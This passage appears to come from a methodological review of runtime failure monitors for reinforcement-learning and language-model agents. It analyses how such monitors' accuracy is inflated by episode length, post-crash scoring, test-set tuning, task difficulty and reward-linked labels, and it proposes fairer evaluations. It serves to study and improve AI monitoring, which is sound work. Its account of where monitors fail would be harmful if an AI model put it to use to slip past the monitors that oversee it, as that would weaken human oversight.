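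SMARLA's second highway version may have learned to rely on episode length. Each row of its data counts the visits to each abstract state, so the counts in a row add up to the number of steps so far. Because the random forest trained on complete episodes, and collisions end episodes early, it could separate many unsafe episodes from safe ones by this total alone.

Zolfagharian and colleagues report behaviour that fits this explanation. With very wide buckets, which leave few abstract states to learn from, the count-based monitor was still accurate on complete episodes. At the start of a live episode, however, it put the risk above the alarm threshold, and the estimate then fell as safe episodes went on. A model that had learned "short episodes are unsafe" would behave the same way. The researchers instead attribute the accuracy to the extra information in the counts, and they dealt with the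 high initial estimates by rejecting bucket widths that produced them. The length explanation is an inference, but training a forest on only the number of steps and measuring its accuracy could test it.

The remedy in training is to use partial episodes balanced by time. *Dream2Discern* (2026), which predicts failures in teams of AI agents, selects equal numbers of partial runs from successes and failures at each ending step, so the outcome cannot be predicted from the step number alone within this pool. *EarlyEval* (2026), a method for stopping agent evaluations early, uses a weaker measure, giving each run the same total weight in training regardless of length. This keeps long runs from dominating but does not remove any link between length and failure.

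### Scores measured after the crash

SMARLA's highway results have a related problem in testing. The paper reports a macro F1 of 82.1% at step 10 and 85% at step 15, but under the main alarm rule, the average alarm comes at step 4.0 and the collision 3.1 steps later, at about step 7. No alarm came before step 2, and each came at least one step before the collision, so none of the predicted collisions can have happened before step 3. If the averages cover the 40 collisions that the monitor predicted, at least 20 of those had happened by step 10, and at least 28 by step 15.

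Judging by the averages, the F1 scores at those steps therefore include many episodes that were already over, unless finished episodes were dropped, which the paper does not say. The percentages quoted for step 10 suggest they were kept. Among all 1,000 test episodes, 33 hits, 26 misses and 8 false alarms would reproduce the paper's weighted precision (96.3%), weighted recall (96.6%) and macro F1. Without the 20 or more episodes that had already ended in a collision, a monitor with the same recall and F1 would have a weighted precision of about 97.5% or higher, so those episodes were probably included.

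The same reconstruction implies only about 8 false alarms at step 10, but 46 safe episodes triggered an alarm at some point (40 if the alarm depends on the forest's estimate alone). The F1 score at a given step apparently uses the monitor's verdict at that step, so an alarm raised at step 4 and withdrawn at step 8 no longer counts, even though a real car would already have braked. If every alarm is final, the monitor has 40 hits, 19 misses and 46 false alarms, for a macro F1 of 76%.

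Finished episodes also affect the claim about how much time is left. Zolfagharian and colleagues report that at step 15, 48% of the episode remains before the car reaches an unsafe state. That figure matches (29 − 15)/29, where 29 is the average length of all highway episodes, nearly all of them safe. The same calculation reproduces their figures for Cart-Pole (45% at step 106) and Mountain-Car (55% at step 50). But unsafe episodes are shorter. In Cart-Pole, adding the average lead time to the average alarm step puts the violations at about step 146, so about 27% of an unsafe episode would remain at step 106, not 45%.

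Results would be clearer if evaluators treated the first alarm in each episode as final and counted it as a hit only if it came before the violation. When comparing scores at a fixed step, they would include only the episodes still running (the *risk set*) and report how many violations were still to come among them. They would measure the remaining time only in episodes that end in a violation.

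### Settings chosen on the test episodes

Zolfagharian and colleagues chose an alarm threshold of 50% after comparing 25%, 50% and 75% on the same 1,000 episodes per environment that supply their main results. They also used those episodes to compare their three alarm rules and, after the weaker highway result, to test the count-based rows. Each choice can favour a setting that happens to suit these particular episodes.

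The size of the effect depends on how many settings are compared and how few violations there are. Suppose nine settings all have a true recall of 70%. With 59 collisions, the standard error of each measured recall is about 6 percentage points, and if the errors were independent, the best of the nine would look about 9 points better than it is. The inflation in SMARLA is probably smaller, because settings tested on the same episodes tend to err in the same direction, and because 50% is the conventional threshold, which SMARLA might have used anyway.

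The bucket width is a bigger concern because performance was very sensitive to it, especially in Mountain-Car. The width was tuned in two stages. The first stage trained forests on 70% of the training episodes and used the other 30% to find a range of widths that classified complete episodes well. The second stage selected the width in that range that gave the earliest and most accurate predictions step by step during an episode. The paper doesn't say which episodes the second stage used. If they were the test episodes, the main results partly reflect how well the width was tuned to them.

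*Nested validation* avoids the problem by keeping every choice inside the training data:

1. Divide the episodes into five parts and set one aside.
2. Divide the other four parts again. Train with each candidate setting on some of these episodes, score it on the rest, and rotate until every part has served as the test.
3. Retrain on all four parts with the best setting.
4. Score the result once on the part set aside, and repeat the whole procedure with each of the five parts in turn.

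The average of the five scores estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the tuning. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model agents, uses this method for monitors that work from a model's internal activations. For rules that stop a run early, it chooses the thresholds on half of the tasks and reports results on the other half, 250 tasks.

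In a simulator, collecting new episodes is an even simpler option. Once Zolfagharian and colleagues had fixed the threshold, the alarm rule and the bucket width, they could have run each agent for another 1,000 episodes and reported only those results. On a real robot, where every failure can do damage, nested validation makes better use of the data.

A monitor's alarm threshold can be too low even when the test set is kept out of the tuning. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) sets the threshold so that a small fixed share of successful episodes trigger a false alarm, and its monitor raises an alarm only after several consecutive frames score above that threshold. But the paper sets the threshold on the same episodes it used to train the monitor. Models usually fit their training data better than new data, so the false-alarm rate in use may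 be higher than intended. Using a third set of episodes only for the threshold would prevent this.

### Related runs on both sides of the split

A nominally separate test set can still contain near copies of the training data, most clearly when individual steps are split at random. Step 12 of a drive may go into training and step 13 into the test, and a monitor that has memorised the drive will recognise step 13. Putting each whole episode in either the training set or the test set avoids this.

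Whole episodes can also be near copies of each other. SMARLA assumes that the agent always takes the same action in the same state, and the standard versions of Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car have no randomness after the starting state. Two episodes with nearly the same starting state will therefore often unfold in nearly the same way. With 2,200 training episodes in each of these environments, many test episodes may closely match a training episode, depending on how widely the starting states varied. Testing on a range of starting states excluded from training would show whether the monitor can do more than recognise near copies.

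Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues put all attempts at a task on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, a monitor can learn from the training runs which tasks usually end in failure. Tasks from the same software repository can still fall on both sides, however. The agent's internal activations identified the repository almost perfectly (AUROC up to 1.00), so a monitor could in principle learn each repository's failure rate. Grouping by repository would be a stricter test.

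### Checkpoints that reveal the ending

To find out how early a monitor works, researchers often score it partway through each run. Some set this checkpoint at a fraction of the run's final length. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for catching failures of AI agents, uses 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. *FIERCE* (2026), which trains robots with feedback from a failure predictor, includes a checkpoint at 50%.

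Evaluating a monitor at a fixed fraction of each run can raise its score, because the number of steps observed reveals the run's length. At a 25% checkpoint, a monitor that has observed 3 steps is in a run of about 12, and one that has observed 20 is in a run of about 80. If failed runs tend to be longer, the number of steps predicts the outcome even if their content is useless. A live monitor can't use such checkpoints, because nobody knows in advance how long the run will be.

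Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the leak by rebuilding Automata, a published predictor that summarises an agent's actions as moves between a small number of states. On runs of a coding agent, its AUROC was 0.630 at a checkpoint 25% of the way through each run, and 0.566 at a checkpoint after a fixed number of turns, chosen to give it about as much of each run. The final length alone gave 0.614. About half of the predictor's apparent advantage over chance therefore disappeared when the checkpoint no longer depended on when the run ended. The size of the leak will differ for reinforcement learning agents, but it can arise wherever run length and outcome are related.

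To keep an episode's final length from influencing the monitor's score, evaluators can place checkpoints at fixed step numbers and exclude the final length from the monitor's inputs. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a failure monitor for language-model agents, uses the final length only to label its training data and to evaluate the monitor afterwards. The labels depend on the final length because they mark whether a failure lies within a given number of steps.

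Evaluating a monitor at fixed steps brings back the problem of finished episodes. In one set of coding runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had 79,929 runs at turn 2 but only 35,554 at turn 20, so a rising AUROC might mean only that the remaining runs were easier to judge. To check, they followed the same 63,657 runs, which all lasted at least ten turns, from turn 1 to turn 10. The AUROC, counting only comparisons between attempts at the same task by the same model, still rose from 0.509 to 0.598, so the monitor did gain information as the runs went on. However, the value at turn 1 does not estimate performance in use, because nobody can tell at that point which runs will reach turn 10.

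## Is the monitor judging this run, or only recognising a hard task?

Suppose the simulated car drives 200 episodes, 100 from an easy start on a nearly empty road and 100 from a hard start in dense traffic. It crashes in 5% of the easy episodes and 40% of the hard ones, which makes 45 collisions and 155 safe drives. A program receives only the starting state and outputs 0.05 for every easy episode and 0.40 for every hard one. Its AUROC is the average over all pairs of one collision and one safe drive, where a pair counts as 1 if the collision has the higher score, ½ if the scores tie, and 0 otherwise.

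| Collision from | Safe drive from | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard start | easy start | 40 × 95 = 3,800 | 3,800 |
| easy start | hard start | 5 × 60 = 300 | 0 |
| easy start | easy start | 5 × 95 = 475 | 237.5 |
| hard start | hard start | 40 × 60 = 2,400 | 1,200 |
| All pairs | | 6,975 | 5,237.5 |

The program produced all its scores before the car moved, yet its AUROC is 5,237.5/6,975 = 0.75, which looks like moderate skill at detecting danger. Episodes from the same start all get the same score, so the AUROC among them is exactly 0.5.

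The 0.75 is a *pooled* AUROC, which compares all runs with each other. The 0.5 is a *within-task* AUROC, which compares only runs of the same agent on the same task or, in this example, from the same start. The program is a *run-blind baseline* because it has no access to the run it scores.

### Splitting the pooled score

The two figures are linked by an identity:

$$A_{\text{pooled}}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

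Here $w$ is the share of safe–unsafe pairs in which both runs come from the same agent and task, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUROC over all other pairs. In the example, $w$ is 2,875/6,975 = 0.41 and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 3,800/4,100 = 0.93, which gives 0.41 × 0.5 + 0.59 × 0.93 = 0.75.

With only two starts, the within-task part still has some weight. With 50 easy and 50 hard starts, at the same crash rates and 100 episodes each, $w$ falls to 0.8%. If a monitor then achieved a perfect within-task score, ranking every collision above every safe drive from the same start, and its cross-start AUROC stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.004.

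If each start occurs only once, $w$ is zero. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a study of language models solving mathematics problems, Bulut (2026) points out that even a high pooled AUROC from such a test cannot by itself show that a predictor has learned anything about the individual attempt. The predictor would also have to beat a run-blind baseline.

Medical statisticians face the same problem with diagnostic tests. A pooled ROC curve includes any accuracy that comes from a background variable associated with the disease, as *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) shows with simulated patients. *ROCnReg* (2020), a paper on software for such analyses, credits Janes and Pepe (2009) with a curve that adjusts for the variable.

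Pooling can also make a monitor look worse than it is. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) notes that a model can rank cases well within every group and still have a poor overall AUROC, because its scores are inconsistent between groups. A car monitor might score drives between 0.1 and 0.2 in fog and between 0.8 and 0.9 in sunshine, and separate safe from unsafe drives perfectly in each. It would still need a different threshold for each kind of weather, so the pooled AUROC matters to an engineer who wants a single threshold.

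### Repeated attempts by language-model agents

Measuring within-task AUROC requires several runs of the same agent on the same task, some successful and some failed. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used four collections of such runs from language-model agents, which work through a task by calling software tools. In these collections, a failure is an unsolved task, such as a software bug the agent did not fix, rather than a safety violation.

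Their main baseline that ignores the run's contents, the *difficulty oracle*, scores each run by the same agent's failure rate on the same task. Their *trajectory predictors* use the opening turns of the run: the number and length of messages, error words, repetition, the variety of tools and the text. The table compares the two on three of the collections.

| | SWE-agent | SWE-rebench | LiveClawBench |
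|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 80,036 | 67,074 | 6,834 |
| Tasks | 3,591 | 6,306 | 134 |
| Language models | 3 | 1 | 17 |
| Same-model, same-task pairs | 0.025% | 0.003% | 0.009% |
| Other attempts' failure rate, pooled AUROC | 0.945 | 0.974 | 0.894 |
| Trajectory predictor, pooled | 0.64–0.75 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.73–0.75 |
| Trajectory predictor, within task | 0.52–0.65 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.50–0.54 |

Same-task pairs make up 0.07% of the total in the fourth collection, so in all four collections more than 99.93% of the pairs compare different tasks, different models or both. The pooled AUROC is therefore practically the same as the cross-task AUROC.

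The clearest case is SWE-rebench. From turn 2 to turn 20, the trajectory predictor had a pooled AUROC of 0.66 to 0.67, but its within-task AUROC was close to 0.50, and every confidence interval included 0.50. The opening turns apparently contain some information about the task's difficulty but no detectable information about the outcome of a particular attempt.

The oracle's within-task AUROC is 0.500 by construction, because it gives every attempt at a task the same score. For the pooled figure, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues left out the run being scored, so that its outcome could not affect its own score. They couldn't do the same within tasks, because removing a failed run lowers the failure rate of the remaining runs. Each failed run would then score lower than each successful run of the same task, and the within-task AUROC would be 0.

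The oracle also requires earlier attempts at the same task, which an engineer may not have. A run-blind predictor that used only the text of the bug report and the name of the repository reached 0.598 on SWE-agent and 0.616 on SWE-rebench, below the trajectory predictors. On LiveClawBench, which includes office and household tasks as well as coding, a predictor that used only the benchmark's labels for difficulty and subject area reached 0.826. This was 0.134 higher than the trajectory predictor, although the labels contain no information about the run.

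On LiveClawBench, adding the complete run to the record of other attempts raised the pooled AUROC from 0.894 to 0.923 but hardly improved the probability estimates. The run alone had a pooled AUROC of 0.726.

### Published monitors and internal activations

These weak results might only mean that the trajectory predictors were poor, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested monitors built by others. They rebuilt one called Automata, for which Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of up to 0.94 on held-out runs in *Automata from Agent Traces*. The rebuilt version seems faithful, since its AUROC on complete SWE-agent runs was 0.806 and the published figure is 0.799. After one turn, however, its AUROC was 0.565 pooled and 0.507 within task. Cho and colleagues had compared their live monitor with a rule that flags every run, which has an AUROC of 0.5. A predictor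 that only recognised hard tasks would also beat that rule. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also ran EarlyEval's released code on SWE-rebench, where its within-task AUROC was 0.49 to 0.52 after one step.

The agent's internal activations could still hold information that its visible behaviour doesn't. To check, the researchers used the fourth collection, in which two open models each attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times. They replayed the runs through the models, recorded the activations at four layers after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, and trained a linear classifier, or *probe*, on them. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. Only one combination of layer and turn was significantly above chance, at 0.551. The same procedure recovered the outcome perfectly when the researchers planted it in the data, so the method would have found a strong signal.

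At every turn in the pooled comparison, a baseline using three measures of the run's length up to that point outscored the best probe by 0.03 to 0.09. Within tasks, the baseline scored 0.502 to 0.503.

None of this rules out a small early signal. For the model with the 0.513 average, the data could exclude within-task AUROCs of about 0.554 or more, but not 0.53. On SWE-agent, a signal did appear later in the run, with the within-task AUROC rising from 0.517 at turn 2 to 0.653 at turn 20. The earlier check on a fixed set of runs showed that the rise up to turn 10 was not due to short runs dropping out. Training a predictor directly to rank attempts at the same task helped only a little, reaching 0.547 at turn 5. On SWE-rebench, the AUROC did not rise through turn 20, perhaps because its agent is stronger, and stronger agents' failures were generally harder to predict.

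The within-task results also cover only part of each collection. A task that an agent always solves, or never solves, provides no pairs, and 22% to 41% of the model–task combinations had mixed outcomes. A task is more likely to count as mixed if the agent attempts it more times. If an agent has a 90% chance of solving a task on each attempt, the chance of at least one success and one failure is 27% in three attempts and 65% in ten.

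Most of the tasks involved coding, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues repeated the run-blind analysis on tau2-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests. Same-task pairs were again rare, at most 0.16% of the total. The failure rate of the other attempts gave a median pooled AUROC of 0.855 across 18 combinations of subject, model and set-up. They didn't test any monitor on these runs, so the check supports their point about pooling but not their finding that early signals are weak.

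### The same pattern in mathematical reasoning

Bulut reached a similar result on models that write out their reasoning before answering. Several studies report that a model's internal states predict whether its answer will be right, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, in some cases from the first four tokens (word fragments). On 192,315 public solutions by the model DeepSeek-R1, a predictor that used only the outcomes of other attempts at the same problem reached an AUROC of 0.873, although it had just one other attempt to use for 92% of the problems.

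Bulut then rebuilt one of the published probes, using 128 problems with 256 attempts each. After four tokens, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the 0.84 in the original study. Within problems, it was 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. Most problems were nearly always solved, so the within-problem figure comes from the 22 with enough failures. Those 22 problems held 94% of all failures.

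There was some information about individual attempts. A probe trained on each problem's deviations from its own average reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. A separate analysis found strong signals in three of the 22 problems, where failures were rare. In two of those three, the failed attempts were between a sixth and a quarter as long as the successful ones, because the model answered without much reasoning. It might be useful for a monitor to catch such failures, but these three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures.

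*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compared several measures of a model's confidence across many models and datasets. One measure had an AUROC of 0.583 between attempts at the same question and 0.801 between attempts at different questions. Its pooled AUROC was 0.799 because 99% of the pairs compared attempts at different questions. In all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure, the AUROC was higher between different questions than within the same question. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also found that predictors of correctness did much worse within questions than across them.

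### When stopping a run pays

A weak within-task signal could still be worth using if it saved money by ending hopeless runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counting how many different tasks an agent solved before the budget ran out. Some policies used difficulty to choose the next task, while others used Automata after five turns to decide whether to stop the current run.

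Choosing tasks by difficulty greatly increased the number solved. With 2 million tokens, one of the two open models solved 53 tasks when it attempted them in order, and 162 when a policy favoured tasks that were easy for the other model and used few tokens. A policy given the true success rates solved 173. Also using the monitor to stop runs early didn't help. It lowered the total by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, depending on the budget, and all of these differences were within the range of chance. Stopping runs early without choosing tasks solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing alone.

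The researchers then simulated monitors of any desired quality. To improve on choosing tasks alone, a monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 at a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 at 5 million. The early monitors they had measured scored 0.50 to 0.55.

A monitor must be fairly accurate to be useful, because stopping a run that would fail saves only its remaining tokens, while stopping a run that would succeed loses a solution. Suppose an agent solves 80% of its tasks, every full run uses the same number of tokens, and the monitor decides after a quarter of them. In 100 runs, a weak monitor that stops 30% of the failures and 20% of the successes (AUROC 0.55) stops 6 failures and 16 successes. The agent then solves 64 tasks using as many tokens as 83.5 full runs. That is 77 tasks per 100 full runs' worth of tokens, compared with 80 without a monitor. A monitor that stops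 80% of the failures and 10% of the successes (AUROC 0.85) raises the rate to 88.

On tasks that the agent solves only 20% of the time, the monitor has more failing runs to stop, and even the weak monitor roughly breaks even. This probably explains why the required AUROC fell as the budget grew. A policy that picks easy tasks first leaves a monitor few failures to catch until the easy tasks run out. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens, but it did at 25 million.

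These thresholds come from one benchmark, a few budgets and recorded rather than live runs. They also concern token use, whereas a safety monitor has to weigh collisions against unnecessary stops. A collision does far more harm than an unnecessary stop, so a safety monitor could be worth having at a much lower AUROC, and 0.84 shouldn't be treated as the minimum.

### What difficulty is good for

One reply to this criticism is that knowing which tasks are hard is useful, and the budget experiment supports it. In the car example, a company with enough safety drivers for half of its trips could assign them to the hard start and have someone on board for 40 of the 45 collisions. It could also avoid that start altogether.

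Reinforcement learning researchers already use such predictions to choose tests. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) trained predictors to find starting conditions in which an agent fails. In the median case, random testing took 198 times as many episodes as this method to find a crash in a driving simulator, and 3,100 times as many to make a simulated humanoid fall. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) trained a classifier on the starting conditions and outcomes from an agent's own training. Searching for starting conditions that the classifier rated as risky exposed 50% more failures than the best existing method.

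However, all of these decisions happen before the run, and none of them needs a monitor that watches it. Knowing how difficult a task is also isn't enough to decide when to apply an emergency brake. If the program from the example controlled the brake, it would stop all 100 drives from the hard start, including the 60 that would have ended safely.

### From tasks to starting states

For an agent in a simulator, the starting state, the level or the traffic seed (the number that determines where the other vehicles appear) serves as the task. Some starts are much more dangerous than others, and the start alone can predict a good deal about the outcome. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied three trained agents. For the agent that parks a car, the start consists of the target slot, the car's position and the occupied slots. For the one that keeps a humanoid upright, it is the humanoid's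 joint positions and velocities, and for the one that drives around a track, it is the track's shape.

DreamTest learns a model of the agent and its environment from the training log. Given a new start, it generates imagined episodes and estimates how likely the agent is to fail, without observing any of the real run. Its AUROC was 0.82 for parking, 0.80 for the humanoid and 0.83 for the track, though it dropped to 0.63 for parking slots that were missing from training. Simpler predictors that map the start directly to an outcome reached at best 0.71, 0.76 and 0.73 on the same three tasks. A monitor that followed the humanoid's joints through whole episodes and achieved a pooled AUROC of 0.80 would have done no better than DreamTest, which needs only the starting pose.

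Xu and colleagues ran the finished agent once from each start, so their data can't show how well a monitor would tell safe episodes from unsafe ones that began from the same start. When they reran starts from the training log, about 8% of the humanoid outcomes and 10% of the driving outcomes changed. Some of these changes may be due to chance, and some to the agent's further learning after the original run.

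The SMARLA evaluation has the same gap. Zolfagharian and colleagues started their agents from many different states, so nearly all of their safe–unsafe pairs compare runs with different starts, and they report no baseline that uses the starting state alone. On the highway, where predicted collisions came after about seven steps, the cars' initial positions might already be a strong clue to which runs would end in a collision. Mittag and colleagues' matched-time comparison did control for the start, but it used injected faults rather than failures that arise on their own.

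A within-start test needs both safe and unsafe runs from the same start. The language-model studies had no difficulty getting both, because language-model agents usually choose their words partly at random, so repeated attempts differ. In SMARLA's Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car tests, nothing is random after the start, so every start is either always safe or always unsafe, and the within-start AUROC is undefined. A run-blind predictor could in principle be perfect, although it may be hard to learn. Evaluators can add realistic randomness after the start, such as sensor noise or variation in how other drivers react. Alternatively, they can group similar starts, such as all episodes on the same track, and compare runs within each group. The result then depends on how broad the groups are, because a broad group still contains easier and harder starts.

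Where outcomes do vary, the test is practical. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 20 times from each of 100 starts, and 4 of the 20 runs from each start end in a violation. A useless monitor would have an expected within-start AUROC of 0.50, and the formula that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give for the spread of chance results puts the standard deviation at about 0.017. A true value of 0.55 would usually be distinguishable from chance. The test takes 2,000 episodes, fewer than the 2,200 used to train SMARLA's monitor for Cart-Pole.

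## Do the violations and faults used in tests stand for real danger?

A monitor that separates safe runs from unsafe ones, even among runs from the same starting point, has only learned to predict the event that researchers chose to call unsafe. The test's construct validity is how well that event represents real danger. This depends on how researchers label episodes and, when they inject faults instead of waiting for failures, on which faults they choose.

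### What SMARLA counts as unsafe

In Cart-Pole, Zolfagharian and colleagues call an episode unsafe only if the cart leaves the track, because the cart could then cause damage. An episode that ends because the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees counts as safe, even though the agent's whole task is to keep the pole up.

At least a dozen of the test episodes counted as safe probably ended early with a dropped pole. The 99 unsafe episodes averaged about 146 steps and all 1,000 averaged 193, so the safe ones must have averaged about 198, not the full 200. No episode was shorter than 118 steps, so a few very short episodes can't explain the difference. An alarm in any of these episodes would count as a false positive, though an engineer might want that alarm if the pole were a load on a warehouse robot.

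In Mountain-Car, the researchers added the unsafe left border so that the monitor would have a violation to predict. In the highway task, a light bump and a crash at full speed get the same label, and a car that reaches the 30-step limit just before an unavoidable crash counts as safe.

### The reward already contains the violation

SMARLA works only from Q-values, so it can use a violation's effect on the reward as a clue, and violations affect the reward in all three environments. In Mountain-Car, the penalty for crossing the left border is 200 points, the same as for 200 steps without reaching the goal. On the highway, the penalty for a collision is 10 points, while the best possible driving earns 0.5 points per step. Cart-Pole has no explicit penalty, but the agent earns a point for every step with the pole upright and nothing more once the cart has left the track.

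On the highway, the researchers then rescale the reward to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, a reward $r$ becomes

$$r'=\frac{r+10}{10.5}$$

The reward is then between about 0.95 and 1 for a safe step, depending on speed and lane, and roughly 0 for a collision. This makes the Q-value mostly a discounted count of the steps left before a crash. With a discount factor of 0.8, a car that never crashes has a Q-value between 4.8 and 5 however it drives, while a car that crashes on its third step has one of about 1.8. Q-values are therefore a much better sign of collisions under these settings than they would be with a penalty of −1 and no rescaling.

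Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that Q-values depend heavily on the reward. They treat this as a reason to choose the bucket width separately for each reward, but don't discuss whether this dependence limits which hazards the monitor can detect.

It probably does. Suppose a delivery robot earns reward only for approaching its goal, and part of the floor has fresh paint that it should not cross. Let $x$ stand for everything about the robot and its goal, and $h$ for the position of the paint. The paint changes neither the reward nor the robot's movement, so a policy trained on this reward has no reason to react to it. If the policy ignores the paint, then for any two positions $h$ and $h'$,

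$$Q\big((x,h),a\big)=Q\big((x,h'),a\big)$$

A monitor given only these Q-values could not tell a robot heading for the paint from one heading for bare floor. A trained network only approximates the Q-values, so its outputs may happen to differ for the paint, but those differences need not be consistently related to danger.

Some hazards affect an agent's Q-values even when the reward function doesn't penalize them. A solid obstacle slows the robot down, which delays its reward and lowers its Q-values. If the agent earns more by going faster, however, breaking a speed limit can coincide with high Q-values. A classifier could learn either pattern, but an alarm triggered by low Q-values would miss the speeding violations.

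### An experiment with a hidden hazard

Testing this requires an environment that records harm separately from reward. DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) was an early suite of environments for studying agent safety. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes its worlds as small grids in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. OpenAI followed with Safety Gym, where simulated robots move about a plane. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended Safety Gym with more robots and tasks.

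Safety-Gymnasium gives the agent a reward for its task and computes a separate *cost* whenever the agent breaks a safety constraint. *SB-TRPO* (2025) explains that in the Goal tasks, the reward depends on progress towards a goal, and the cost covers events such as contact with a hazard. *AutoCost* (2023) used the original Safety Gym and describes its "hazards" as dangerous but non-physical areas and its "pillars" as fixed obstacles. A robot can drive through a hazard without slowing down.

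Agents trained only on reward don't avoid these dangers by themselves. Ji and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the cost, on 26 single-robot tasks. The agents exceeded the cost limit on all 26, by factors from 1.3 to 38. An experiment would therefore have plenty of violations to work with. It could proceed as follows:

1. Train a DQN agent on a Goal task with the cost left out of the reward. The robots' controls are continuous and SMARLA needs discrete actions, so the agent would choose from a fixed set of pushes and turns.
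2. Run the agent on thousands of random layouts, and record its Q-values, its position and the cost at every step.
3. Train another network on the same recordings to estimate what the Q-values of this policy would be if each unit of cost carried a penalty.
4. Fit one monitor to the original Q-values and another to the penalised ones, and measure how well each predicts that the robot will enter a hazard within, say, the next 20 steps.

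The short window matters because an agent this careless would probably enter a hazard in most episodes, leaving few safe ones for comparison. Using the same recordings for both monitors also matters, because an agent trained with the penalty would drive differently, and comparing two agents would mix the effects of the Q-values and the driving.

If the penalised Q-values predict hazards well and the original ones do no better than the robot's distance from its goal, the monitor can only warn of dangers that someone has already included in the reward. If both do well, Q-values contain indirect information about the hazard even without the penalty. Repeating the experiment with pillars, which physically affect the robot, would show how much that effect helps prediction.

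The designers of such a suite still choose which constraints to include. Ji and colleagues say that their suite doesn't cover every kind of constraint, in particular those that concern people working alongside a machine, and that results may not transfer to complex real applications.

### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

Out-of-distribution detectors don't need a list of violations, but they respond to unfamiliar situations, which can differ from dangerous ones in two ways. The table shows what a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations would do on the highway.

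| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | Steady traffic: no alarm, correctly | Cutting in close ahead of a lorry, as the car often did in training: no alarm, a miss |
| Unfamiliar | An evenly spaced convoy in a far lane: a false alarm | A vehicle coming the wrong way: a correct alarm |

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how often the two mismatches occur in image classification. They call an input *out of model scope* if the classifier gets it wrong, whether or not the input looks like the training data. They paired 27 sets of unusual images with two types of network, for 54 combinations, and simulated a perfect detector that flagged every unusual image and no normal one.

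Even when the unusual images showed kinds of objects the classifier had never learned, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also makes mistakes on normal images. The detector missed more when the unusual images were distorted versions of familiar ones. In one example, a network classifies 93.7% of the original test images correctly, but only 55.2% after a strong increase in brightness. If the test contains each image in both versions, a perfect detector of brightened images catches 88% of the network's errors, but 55% of its alarms are false because the network still classifies those images correctly.

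The choice of target also changes which monitor looks best. Of the six real monitors that Guérin and colleagues compared, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of the classifier's errors but not the largest share of the unusual images.

These experiments concern single images, where an error is immediate and easy to check. A driving agent can make a poor choice without causing harm, so "wrong" and "unsafe" differ more for it than for a classifier. Removing misclassified images from one monitor's examples of normal data slightly raised the share of errors it caught, from 75% to 77%. As a sensible precaution, a designer who fits a detector to a driving agent's runs could likewise leave out those with crashes or near misses, so that the detector does not learn to treat them as normal.

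### The choice of fault decides the verdict

Researchers who test out-of-distribution detectors usually create the unusual situations themselves. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied or divided physical constants in Cart-Pole by up to 10, and those in Pendulum, another balancing task, by up to 20. In the video game Pong, they corrupted the images.

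The best result in Cart-Pole was an AUROC of 0.993, with a pole four times the normal length. The detector was an ensemble of networks trained from different random starting weights, and it used their disagreement as its score. Another method reached 0.992 under eight times normal gravity. In Pendulum, the best result was only 0.727. All of these are the highest scores from many altered versions of each environment, up to 90 in Cart-Pole, so they are weak evidence of how well the detectors handle a typical change. A longer pole might stand for a robot carrying an unexpected load, but a warehouse robot will never operate under eight times normal gravity.

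Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro kept only the altered versions in which the trained agent failed. This links the faults to actual failures, which many tests don't do. It also removes every change the agent could cope with, so the benchmark can't show whether a detector raises false alarms over harmless changes.

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, object to a different feature of earlier tests. Those tests add either noise that is independent at every step or a lasting change such as altered gravity. Real disturbances often persist in a less obvious way: a smudge on a camera lens, for example, produces similar errors in one reading after another. The researchers therefore generated noise that depends on its own past,

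$$Y_t=\phi\,Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise and $\phi$ controls how much of the previous error remains. In another version, the noise depends on its value two steps earlier.

The agents trained with uncorrelated noise. During each test episode, the noise became correlated at a random time. According to the paper, its magnitude stayed the same so that a detector would have to notice the pattern and not the size. With $\phi=0.95$, the value in the paper's illustration, the total noise becomes about 3.2 times as large unless $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks to 31% of its former size. The printed formula doesn't include this correction, so a reader needs the code to check that the magnitude stayed the same.

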